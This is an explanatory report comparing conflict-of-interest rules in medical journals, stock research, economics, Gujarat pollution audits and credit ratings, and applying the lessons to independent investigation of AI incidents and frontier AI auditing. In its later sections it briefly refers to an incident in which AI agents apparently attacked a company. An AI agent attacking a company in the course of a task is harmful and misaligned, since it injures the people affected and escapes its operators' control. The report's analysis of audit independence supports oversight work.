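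Two of the journal's former editors-in-chief, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, and a colleague objected in *The BMJ*. They compared authors to judges, who must step aside from a case if they could profit from its outcome, because nobody else can easily tell whether the money has affected their judgement. This is a good argument against relying on disclosure, since the trials found that doctors and reviewers often do not adjust for a declared tie. It is a weaker response to the shortage of authors, because a court can usually find another judge.

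*The BMJ*, by contrast, announced a ban on authors with relevant company ties in 2014. It applied the same rule to entire expert panels two years later, when it began publishing its own guidelines.

Stricter rules may reduce bias. The FDA tightened its limits on committee members' conflicts of interest in 2008. Nejstgaard and colleagues note that the one study restricted to later meetings found a weaker link between ties and votes than the three studies that covered earlier meetings, and they offer the new rules as a possible explanation. With only four studies, the difference could easily be a coincidence.

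### Were independent authors scarce?

The evidence that authors without company ties are scarce is limited. The editors of the *New England Journal* were well placed to know how many people had turned them down, but they also had a stake, because a looser rule made their own work easier. Their account gets some support from Leuz and colleagues, who report that the FDA also revised a ban on advisers with company ties because it struggled to find doctors without them.

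Figures from Denmark suggest that the shortage varied by field. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 254 authors of 45 Danish guidelines and found that 135 (53%) had conflicts. Only two guidelines had no conflicted author, and hardly any carried a conflict of interest statement. But the researchers found no conflicts for the other 119 authors, and the share with conflicts was only 14% in the anaesthetists' society and 23% in the paediatricians'. An editorial needs only one or two authors, so an editor in most of these specialties would have had plenty of people to ask.

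Authors without company ties might not have been the people the editor wanted. If companies choose the most productive researchers, a ban would exclude many of the best-known names, and the citation figures from Leuz and colleagues suggest that it would. That would not necessarily make editorials worse, because someone who judges other people's trials needs to understand statistics and the disease, but does not need to have run a trial for the manufacturer. None of these studies compared the accuracy of editorials before and after a ban, which is the comparison a journal would need. *The BMJ*'s choice at least suggests that its editors expected to find enough independent authors to fill a general medical journal.

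### Expertise in AI companies

AI researchers also have close ties to industry. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) classified author affiliations in 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. About 28% of the papers had at least one author affiliated with a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. The field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts, so Bosten and Kleinberg proposed adding a simple statement or checkbox. They also suggested comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. Because each researcher would serve as their own comparison, this would help test whether joining a company changes researchers' work or companies attract researchers whose work already suits them.

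By this count, there is no general shortage of AI researchers outside companies, since 72% of the papers had only academic authors. The true number of independent experts is smaller, because the count includes affiliations but not grants, free computing power or shares. It also doesn't measure how many academics understand the largest models, which few universities could afford to build.

The bigger difference from medicine is access to evidence. A cardiologist with no company ties could read the published studies of calcium-channel blockers and write about them, but an independent AI researcher could not have read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack unless OpenAI allowed it. A journal or regulator could apply the *New England Journal*'s original rule to commentary on published incident reports, and would probably find enough qualified people. But applying the rule to the incident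 analysis itself would exclude most of the people who can see what happened, unless the journal or regulator could also give outsiders the records.

Guideline bodies such as the World Health Organization and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence have a less drastic policy of minimising both the number of authors with conflicts of interest and their role. In an AI investigation, company engineers could explain the logs while people without a stake decided what had caused the harm. Even the *New England Journal*'s relaxed limit of $10,000 would keep many of those engineers from writing the conclusions, because shares in a leading AI company can be worth more than that.

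## Stock analysts and financial economists

The share price shows within a year or two how good a stock analyst's recommendation was, whereas it can take years to learn whether a medical editorial was right about a drug, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. Finance researchers can therefore test whether experts with a stake gave worse advice, and not only whether their advice was more favourable.

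### Why a bank's analysts praise its clients

When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it hires an investment bank as underwriter to set the price and find buyers. The same bank usually employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. Investors want accurate advice, while the company wants publicity and a rising share price, and it will need a bank again when it next raises money.

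*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) describes how this pressure reached individual analysts. Analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who did not. In surveys of executives who took their companies public in the 1990s, about 75% said the quality of a bank's research department and the reputation of its analyst were key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. In 1992, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a Morgan Stanley memo that set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

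Analysts also had a reputation to protect, because their pay depended partly on an annual poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions. Only two of the poll's four categories, stock picking and earnings estimates, rewarded accuracy. The other two were written reports and overall service.

Even analysts at firms that do no underwriting have reasons to rate companies favorably. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, point out that a "buy" recommendation brings in more trading commissions than a "sell", because mostly only people who already own a stock can sell it. Company managers also complain about low ratings and sometimes stop talking to the analysts who give them. METR's staff described much the same worry about losing access to AI companies.

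### How the recommendations performed

An underwriter's analyst might still give better advice than anyone else, because the bank investigates a company closely before selling its shares. Michaely and Womack tested this on 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 new "buy" recommendations, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms, and compared each share's return with the returns of similarly sized companies.

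| Average return compared with similar-sized companies | Underwriter's analyst said "buy" | Another firm's analyst said "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Three months after it | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| One year after it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year the gap was 18.4 percentage points, or 15.5 after adjusting for company size, industry and the timing of the recommendation. Lack of skill can't explain the gap, because at 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the shares their analysts recommended did better when another bank had taken the company public. The first row of the table also suggests that underwriters' analysts were supporting clients whose shares had started to fall.

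Michaely and Womack also report a larger gap over the two years from the IPO, when companies recommended only by their own underwriter lagged by 18.1% and those recommended only by other firms were 45% ahead. That comparison is less fair because it includes gains from before the recommendation, and the other analysts tended to pick shares that had already risen. The averages also make the results of the advice look more predictable than they were. In the year after the recommendation, 41% of the underwriters' picks beat similar companies, compared with 51% of the other analysts' picks. Knowing who employed the analyst was therefore useful to someone buying dozens of shares, but they could infer little from it about any one share.

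The underwriters' analysts may have believed what they wrote. A company tends to hire the bank that values it most highly, so the winning bank's analyst may honestly overrate it. Michaely and Womack described their results to 26 finance professionals and asked whether honest overrating or a deliberate favour to clients explained them better. Twenty-three chose the deliberate favour, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, whose answer went against their own industry's interest. But these were opinions about other people's motives, and the survey offered only two options.

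*Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) tested whether analysts' optimism was sincere. Analysts often issue a recommendation and an earnings forecast at the same time, and small investors follow the recommendation but not the forecast. Sincere optimists should be optimistic in both. Analysts affiliated with an underwriter instead tended to combine more favourable recommendations with less optimistic forecasts, which suggests that many inflated their recommendations deliberately. Emails that New York's attorney general published in 2002 also show Merrill Lynch analysts privately disparaging internet companies whose shares they were recommending to the public.

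The law paper *Conflict or Credibility* defends the practice, arguing that favourable research from an underwriter was a believable signal of good inside news, which companies could not easily publish themselves because of the risk of lawsuits. But if the signal had been reliable, the shares should have done well afterwards, and in Michaely and Womack's sample they did badly.

### Which investors allowed for the bias

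Prices rose less after an underwriter's recommendation than after anyone else's, so some investors were already discounting it. To find out which ones, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, studied trades on the New York Stock Exchange (from 1993 to 2002 in the paper's 2004 version). They attributed large trades to institutions such as pension funds and small trades to individuals, then looked for unusual buying or selling after each recommendation.

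| Analyst's recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy, analyst not affiliated with an underwriter | Bought | Bought |
| Strong buy, affiliated analyst | Did not buy | Bought just as eagerly |
| Buy | No unusual trading | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No unusual trading |

Large traders in effect read every recommendation as one step lower than stated, and discounted those from affiliated analysts further. This was sensible because only 4.5% of all recommendations were negative, so "hold" was close to the bottom of the scale analysts actually used. Small traders took the recommendations literally. Investors who did so lost money, and they lost significantly more when they followed affiliated analysts.

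Individual investors may not have known which analysts had a conflict of interest, because looking up a company's underwriters takes time. Malmendier and Shanthikumar think this explains only part of the difference. An investor who knew only that analysts in general were too positive should still have sold on a "hold". Some research firms had no investment bank, so their independence was easy to see. Their recommendations were the least inflated, but individual investors did not respond to them any differently than to others.

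Some research suggests that biased analysts did not mislead the market. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter?*, also covered companies that a bank hoped to win as clients, and services such as merger advice. They too found that larger conflicts went with more favourable recommendations. But prices and trading volumes responded as if investors had allowed for this, and returns over the following year did not depend on the size of the conflict. The result on returns is hard to reconcile with Michaely and Womack's, which came from new companies in only two years. The result on prices is easier to reconcile with Malmendier and Shanthikumar's, because large traders can correct the market price while individuals go on making poor choices.

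### The rules of 2002 and the settlement of 2003

After the internet share boom collapsed, American regulators tried to reduce analysts' conflicts of interest as well as have them disclosed. In May 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved new rules from the New York Stock Exchange and from NASD, which then supervised brokers. Bankers could no longer supervise analysts or approve their reports, and a bank could not pay analysts for particular deals or promise a company favourable research.

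The rules also required each report to show what percentage of the bank's ratings were "buy", "hold" and "sell", and how many of the companies in each group had recently been its banking clients. This disclosure was unusually useful because readers who saw that a bank rated nearly everything a "buy" could tell that they would learn very little from that rating.

The Global Research Analyst Settlement went further, but it applied only to the banks that signed it, ten in 2003 and two more in 2004. Roland (2025), in *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement*, puts its value at $875 million, excluding the money the banks had to spend on independent research and investor education. Including that money, the original ten paid about $1.4 billion.

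Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) lists information barriers, funding for independent research, and standard disclosures as the settlement's three main parts. The barriers gave research and banking separate budgets and managers. Analysts could not help bankers pitch for business, and bankers had no say in what analysts were paid or which companies they covered. The disclosures warned investors that the bank did business with companies it wrote about and told them where to find independent research. For five years, each bank had to buy independent research from at least three outside firms and offer it to customers for free. A consultant with no ties to the bank chose the firms, so the bank could not pick those most likely to agree with it.

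*Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) found that "buy" ratings fell from 74% of the total in mid-2000 to 42% in mid-2003, while "sell" ratings rose from 2% to 17%. The fall in "buy" ratings began two years before the new rules, as share prices were collapsing, so the rules cannot be the whole explanation. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) provides better evidence because it compared affiliated analysts with others. After the reforms, affiliated analysts were no more likely than others to issue favourable ratings, but they were still reluctant to issue negative ones. Favourable ratings also became rarer and more informative, while neutral and negative ratings became more common and less informative.

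It is less clear that the independent research helped much. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) compared investment banks with independent research firms from 1996 to mid-2003, before the settlement's free research began. The independent firms' "buy" recommendations outperformed the banks' by almost 8 percentage points a year, mostly because the banks were slow to downgrade falling shares after the market peaked in 2000. But the banks' "hold" and "sell" recommendations did better by about 4.5 points a year. Independent analysts were therefore less biased, but not better at everything. Similarly, an outside AI evaluator may be more candid than a company's engineers but know less about the system.

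The settlement offered the research mainly to individual investors, the group that had ignored independent analysts in Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data. Giving them more of it for free did not address that problem. After five years, the banks no longer had to buy it.

The rest of the settlement lasted much longer. A court loosened some of its terms in 2010. In 2015 FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator and NASD's successor, adopted Rule 2241, which covers the same conflict at all its member firms. In June and December 2025, the banks asked to be released from the remaining terms. According to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the agency agreed on 5 December that ending them was in the public interest, subject to court approval. That month, Freshfields described the terms as already terminated. Rule 2241 still applies to the banks.

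Most of the public arguments for ending the settlement came from interested parties. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) explains that the banks argued newer and broader rules had made the settlement's restrictions unnecessary. FINRA's chief executive, Cook, agreed with the SEC's decision in *Time to Move On*, but FINRA had written the replacement rule. The banks and Cook may well be right that having two sets of rules was wasteful. The restriction most at risk is the firewall limiting conversations between analysts and bankers. It was expensive because it was strict, but it did not depend on investors noticing a conflict or knowing what to do about it.

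### Economists paid by financial firms

A bank's name appears on its analysts' reports, so readers can at least see who employs them. Academic economists who commented on the 2008 financial crisis usually did so under a university's name. The documentary *Inside Job* drew attention to how many of them also worked for financial firms.

Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein (2012), in *Dangerous interconnectedness*, studied 19 prominent economists who belonged to two groups proposing financial reforms. Fifteen had worked with private financial firms, for example as founders, directors or consultants. Thirteen of the 15 never mentioned these ties in any of the academic papers from 2005 to 2009 that Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein checked. Of the 11 who also wrote for the press, gave interviews or testified, eight never mentioned their ties there. The most open economist, who had co-founded a firm and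 often wrote in support of its new product, disclosed a tie 45% of the time.

These economists were not a random sample, and the search probably missed some consulting work because it relied on CVs and media archives. Reuters found a somewhat better disclosure record in a larger group of 82 academics, who gave 96 testimonies to Congress between late 2008 and early 2010. They failed to disclose their financial ties in almost a third of those testimonies.

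The study provides much less evidence about whether the ties affected anyone's opinions. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein scored each economist's proposals from 0% to 100% according to how strictly they would regulate finance. The 19 scored between 8% and 36%, while a group of more left-leaning economists scored 92%. Epstein helped run that group, and the two researchers designed the scale. Their table gives little sign that money explains this gap. The 15 economists with ties averaged 29%, and the other four averaged 30%. Most of them had signed joint proposals, which brought their scores closer together, but the averages for their individual proposals were also close, at 11% and 12%. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein acknowledge that the sample was far too small to settle the question, and suggest that shared training and ideology also played a part.

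Disclosure improved quickly under pressure. Epstein circulated a petition for a code of conduct that about 300 economists signed, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. By April 2011, ten of the 19 had posted disclosure statements on their websites. In 2012 the American Economic Association began requiring authors in its journals to disclose support from interested parties worth at least $10,000 over the previous three years. They must also say whether an interested party supplied their data.

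The rule covers papers in the association's journals, but the association only urges economists to follow the same principles in newspaper articles and testimony, which reach more of the public. The association adopted a short code in 2018 that mentions disclosing conflicts, so *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Academic Economists in Law and Policymaking* (Conlow, 2024) goes too far in saying that economics has no code of ethics or rules requiring disclosure. Still, economists have much weaker obligations than doctors or lawyers.

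### How much readers discount conflicted research

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, tried to measure how disclosing a conflict of interest affects readers' trust. They surveyed members of leading economics networks, a larger group of ordinary academic economists, and 1,500 members of the American public. Each respondent read up to nine short descriptions of a study's findings and rated how much they believed each one. Respondents were then told of a possible conflict of interest, chosen at random from several versions, and reported how it changed their trust.

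Trust in the economics findings fell by about 30% on average. It fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading economists.

| What readers learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper before release | −52% |
| That company had given up its right to review | +12% |
| The author received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
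| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The author was seeking a seat on a company board | −42% |
| The data were private, and the result favoured the industry | −27% |
| The data were private, and the result went against the industry | −13% |
| The author had already written a book with the same conclusion | −12% |

Making the fee a hundred times larger changed readers' trust surprisingly little, and control over the text reduced it more than any payment did. By that standard, Anthropic's power to veto METR's October review should reduce trust in the review more than a large fee would. Readers also discounted results that went against the data supplier's interest. That was probably too harsh, since a company that controls the data has no obvious reason to help produce a finding that hurts it.

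Economists were more forgiving of conflicts of interest that are common in their own field. When a paper on share trading was by someone who had received $1 million in consulting fees, financial economists' trust fell by 15%, while that of economists who study industry and competition fell by 36%. When a paper on supermarket mergers was by a well-paid expert witness, trust fell by 39% among financial economists and 23% among the other group. Specialists might know more about how much bias to expect, but Barrios and colleagues think they are reluctant to admit a bias they may share. AI researchers may similarly be too lenient when they judge an evaluator who has friends at AI companies.

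The fall in trust when readers learn of a conflict understates how much less they value a conflicted paper, because they already suspected that it might have one. Suppose readers give a paper with no conflict 100 points of trust and a conflicted one 61, and expect 39% of papers to have a conflict. They will give a paper about 85 points before they know which kind it is. Learning of a conflict lowers that to 61, a fall of 28%, but they value the paper 39% less than one without a conflict. Barrios and colleagues report this 39% as the average discount. They took the share of papers with conflicts from five years of the *American Economic Review*, where the most common conflict was the use of data that other researchers could not freely obtain.

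The exact size of the discount is uncertain. Respondents answered in words, and the researchers counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as a 50% fall. Respondents also knew that the survey was about conflicts of interest, and only 18% of the leading economists and 8% of the ordinary ones replied. The differences between types of conflict are more reliable, because they don't depend much on how the researchers converted words into numbers.

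### Does the discount match the bias?

Barrios and colleagues argue that the discount is roughly justified. Their main test uses research on quantitative easing, a policy in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. In a study by Fabo and colleagues, every paper with a central bank author found that the policy had significantly raised output, compared with half of the other papers. Barrios and colleagues calculated that a reader who knew this should trust a paper 16% less after learning that an author worked for a central bank. In their survey, trust fell by 14.5% for what they considered the closest equivalent, an author who had been an expert witness for the US Department of Justice and whose pay was not specified.

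That match is less impressive than it looks, because 14.5% is the average of two results reported elsewhere in the paper. The fall for such a witness was 21% when readers learned of a $400,000 fee, but 8% when they learned nothing about pay. In the second case, readers discounted only about half as much as they should have by that calculation.

Medicine offers far more evidence, and it shows that the effect of industry funding depends on the type of study. Barrios and colleagues combined 53 papers and found that if independent studies had a 50% chance of a result favouring the manufacturer, industry-funded ones would have a 58% chance. The figure was 56% for randomised trials but 96% for observational studies, in which researchers have more freedom over methods. Putting these figures into the formula that Barrios and colleagues used for central banks gives a justified discount of about 8%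 for the average industry-funded study, 6% for a randomised trial and 31% for an observational study. These are rough estimates, and they apply bias measured in medicine to a survey about economics. But they suggest that a 39% discount is much too large for a rigorous trial and roughly right for work that leaves the author plenty of discretion.

Readers may also discount less in practice than they say in surveys. In the *American Economic Review* and another economics journal, papers with conflicts of interest received about as many citations as papers without them. In medicine, however, Leuz and colleagues found that experts who choose articles for family doctors were 7% to 16.5% less likely to recommend one with a disclosed conflict. Citations to authors' earlier articles also fell when new journal rules made them reveal company ties. Barrios and colleagues suggest that experts may not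 act on their doubts for fear of offending powerful authors. People may also express more suspicion when a survey asks about it, as doctors seem to have done in some of the medical trials.

Barrios and colleagues want universities, courts and people who write literature reviews to apply a standard discount to conflicted papers. A single rate would discount careful and careless work equally, and the medical figures show how much the right rates can differ. More practically, they also propose that journals publish the agreements under which companies supply data, and reject papers that a supplier could review for any reason except confidentiality. METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident would satisfy the disclosure rule, because they disclosed their terms, but it might break the rule on review, because OpenAI's comments on the drafts also led to changes in emphasis and tone.

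## The Gujarat experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

Readers who discount a report because its author has a conflict of interest still have to guess what an author without one would have written. Economists measured this difference in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose and paid the firms that audit factories for pollution, then had other people measure the same pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

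### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent its report to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

The court had included several safeguards against bias. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, by far the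 most common kind in the study. Many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements, so an honest auditor would have been more expensive than its competitors as well as less welcome to factories.

### What the researchers changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board to study 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly picked about half to enter a new system in 2009, and the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

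In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. Auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit if they were in the half whose readings best matched those of the colleges, 40,000 if they were in the next quarter, and 35,000 if they were in the least accurate quarter.

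Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. Those results affected nobody's pay and did not go to the regulator. The researchers could therefore compare, under both systems, what auditors reported with what the colleges found. The colleges used the same methods at the same places in each factory, and the rules barred them from auditing these factories, so they had no future business to protect.

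### Readings just under the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting came from particulates, the fine particles in smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working for the factories reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The second row of the table covers all the pollutants and is calculated from the researchers' estimates.

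| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: colleges | New system: auditors | New system: colleges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| Any pollutant at or below its limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

The colleges did not find the cluster of readings just under the limit that the auditors had reported, so it can't be explained by factories cleaning up just enough to pass. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please clients had no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier, so many auditors were probably making up readings that would attract no attention.

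Under the old system, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges'. Under the new system, the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the new system still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit.

Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, so the researchers could compare each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when working under the new system. When the comparison also controlled for the pollution the colleges had measured, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

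Factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the estimate depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

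All four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network that exists partly to promote experiments like this one. J-PAL's summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, overstates the result. It reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", but the original paper found no significant change in air pollution.

### Which of the changes mattered

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few factories to test the changes separately, and they expected some to fail alone. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even with some rechecking. If auditors got a higher fee but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money and go on inventing numbers. The researchers estimated that an honest audit cost about 26,000 rupees more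 to carry out, while the new system paid only 21,000 more, so without checks the average auditor would have made more money by cheating.

Two results suggest that checking accuracy and rewarding it each helped. The pollution that auditors reported at factories in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. Auditors also became more accurate at factories that hired them directly if the colleges had recently rechecked one of the auditors' clients. But neither comparison was randomized, and the one for payments assumes that nothing else changed at the same time.

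The package therefore removed a conflict of interest and also gave auditors a stake in being right. Copying only the lottery and the central pool might not produce the same results.

Gujarat later adopted most of the package. According to 3ie (2019), one of the study's funders, in 2012 the board approved random allocation, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and it introduced them in January 2015. 3ie does not list the accuracy payments among the changes. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither factories nor officials can choose them. Factories still pay for their audits, but J-PAL reports that the charge is fixed.

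India's national rules are less consistent. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment of auditors in one rule, but in another it lists audits assigned by the factory's own management among an auditor's duties. It leaves fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that can arise from how auditors are paid.

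### When Standard and Poor's changed who paid

Credit rating agencies provide a better test of the effect of payment alone. Standard and Poor's (S&P) grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. It used to charge investors for its ratings, but in July 1974 it started charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this difference in timing to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

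S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds with a greater conflict of interest, either because they probably brought in larger fees or because their issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

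This effect is much milder than the false reporting in Gujarat. Investors could compare S&P's rating with Moody's, and a default could later embarrass an agency that had been too generous, whereas Gujarat's auditors had little to fear from anyone checking their work.

A higher rating is not necessarily less accurate, however. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that companies share more private information with an agency they pay. Agencies paid by issuers became better than agencies paid by investors at predicting defaults, and predicted them sooner, so S&P may have been too harsh before 1974 because it had too little information. Bonsall presents this as a reinterpretation of the results of Jiang and colleagues. It could explain why ratings rose for weaker companies, where private information is probably most useful, but it is less clear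 why better information would raise ratings mainly for bonds whose issuers paid larger fees.

Later studies do not settle the matter. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, found that Moody's became more generous than S&P after it sold shares to the public in 2000, particularly towards clients where its conflict of interest was greater. They found little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which was paid by investors, and found that neither payment model was consistently better. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

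S&P's ratings changed when its source of income did, without any new system of checks. The S&P case lacks an agreed measure of the truth, which Gujarat had. Together, the two cases support the conclusion that changing who chooses and pays professionals can change what they find, and in Gujarat it made their findings more accurate. Studies of disclosure mostly could not test this because they usually left the conflict of interest in place.

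Regulators have rarely acted on this. Duflo and colleagues knew of no other market where someone other than the audited party hired the auditor. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress told the SEC to study a system that would assign rating agencies to complex financial products instead of letting issuers choose them. The SEC was to create such a system if it judged this necessary or appropriate. In its December 2012 report, the SEC compared that system with two alternatives and recommended a roundtable, according to the law firm Orrick.

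### From factory audits to AI incidents

The 80% fall in false reports is a poor guide to how much AI incident analyses could improve, because Gujarat's auditors were making up measurements and there is no evidence that METR or Quinn Emanuel did anything similar. The modest shift at S&P is probably a closer comparison for professionals who publish under their own names and expect criticism.

A lottery also needs enough qualified people. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and they offered to do more audits than the new system needed. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. They also specialise, with Apollo Research concentrating on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. A random draw could easily pick a team with the wrong expertise,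 or one with close friends at the company under investigation.

But the lottery was mainly meant to stop factories from choosing or dismissing their auditors. A public body could do the same for AI by choosing investigators from a short approved list, matching them to the incident and excluding anyone with close ties to the company. Companies could lobby the officials who choose, though, while Gujarat's software is harder to influence.

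Rechecking is more difficult, because no instrument measures why an AI agent attacked a company. Still, a second team could check many of the claims in an incident report, such as how many agents took part, when staff received a warning, and what a particular transcript contains. The Hugging Face investigators did something similar with their random sample of messages. A properly preserved computer log stays the same, so in one way it is better suited to rechecking than smoke, which is gone by the time the second team arrives.

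The cause of an incident would remain a matter of judgement. A second team could write its own explanation before reading the first one, which would at least show how much the explanation depends on the investigator. Payments for accuracy should not cover these explanations, because investigators who earned more for agreeing with a second team would have a reason to give the most predictable answer.

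The biggest obstacle is that the company usually holds the logs after an AI incident, whereas in Gujarat the colleges could sample the same chimney as the auditor. Even if a lottery had chosen the Hugging Face investigators and a central pool had paid them, they would have started with the same misleading set of transcripts. Investigators would also need a legal right to the evidence. India's national rules already allow auditors assigned by the government to enter a site, take samples and obtain relevant documents, but this power does not cover audits that a factory arranges for itself.

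The rarity of serious incidents matters less. A 20% chance of a recheck can deter an auditor who files many reports, but it would do little to deter an investigator who writes one every few years. A regulator could instead recheck every major investigation, since there would be so few. It would need to collect the money in advance, for example through a yearly levy on AI companies. Otherwise each company would negotiate the investigator's budget when it had the most to lose from a thorough investigation.

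None of this helps with incidents that nobody reports. About 30% of the factories in Gujarat filed no audit in a given year, and the researchers suspected that under the old system these included especially dirty factories. Someone also has to act on accurate reports. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of the pollution board in the state of Bihar, told Mongabay India that even if auditors report violations, the authorities "will need to do something about it". In Gujarat, the factories that cleaned up were mostly those that could expect severe penalties.

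### The frontier AI auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed plan so far for giving outsiders a regular role in checking AI companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' claims about safety and security using confidential information, and to carry out extra reviews after serious incidents. Their plan covers far more than incident analysis, but it raises the same problems of who picks the auditors and who pays them.

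They write that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they recognise that fixed fees alone would not prevent these problems. They propose safeguards including standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a limit on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. In other fields that limit is often 10% or 15%, but they think it may have to be higher for AI because there are so few leading companies to audit.

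Few people understand these systems well, and many of them own shares in the companies that build them, so the proposal would bar only the lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them. This would keep valuable expertise available, but it would rely on disclosure for people whose work may determine what the lead auditor concludes.

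Brundage and colleagues discuss paying auditors with money from insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy, or fees from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They cite the Gujarat experiment as one of the few pieces of evidence on such alternatives, and recommend more research without choosing between them. Their caution is reasonable, since nobody has tested these arrangements on AI companies. They are particularly interested in insurers, who need accurate estimates of risk. That makes sense for routine audits, but after an incident an insurer may have to pay for the damage, and would then have a stake in finding a cause that the policy does not cover.

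The recommendations on selecting auditors could have been firmer. Standard contracts may make it harder for a company to shop around for favourable terms, but the company can still hire whichever auditor it expects to be most sympathetic. The Gujarat results cannot prove that taking away this choice would be enough, but they give a regulator good reason to try it together with rechecks of the auditor's work.

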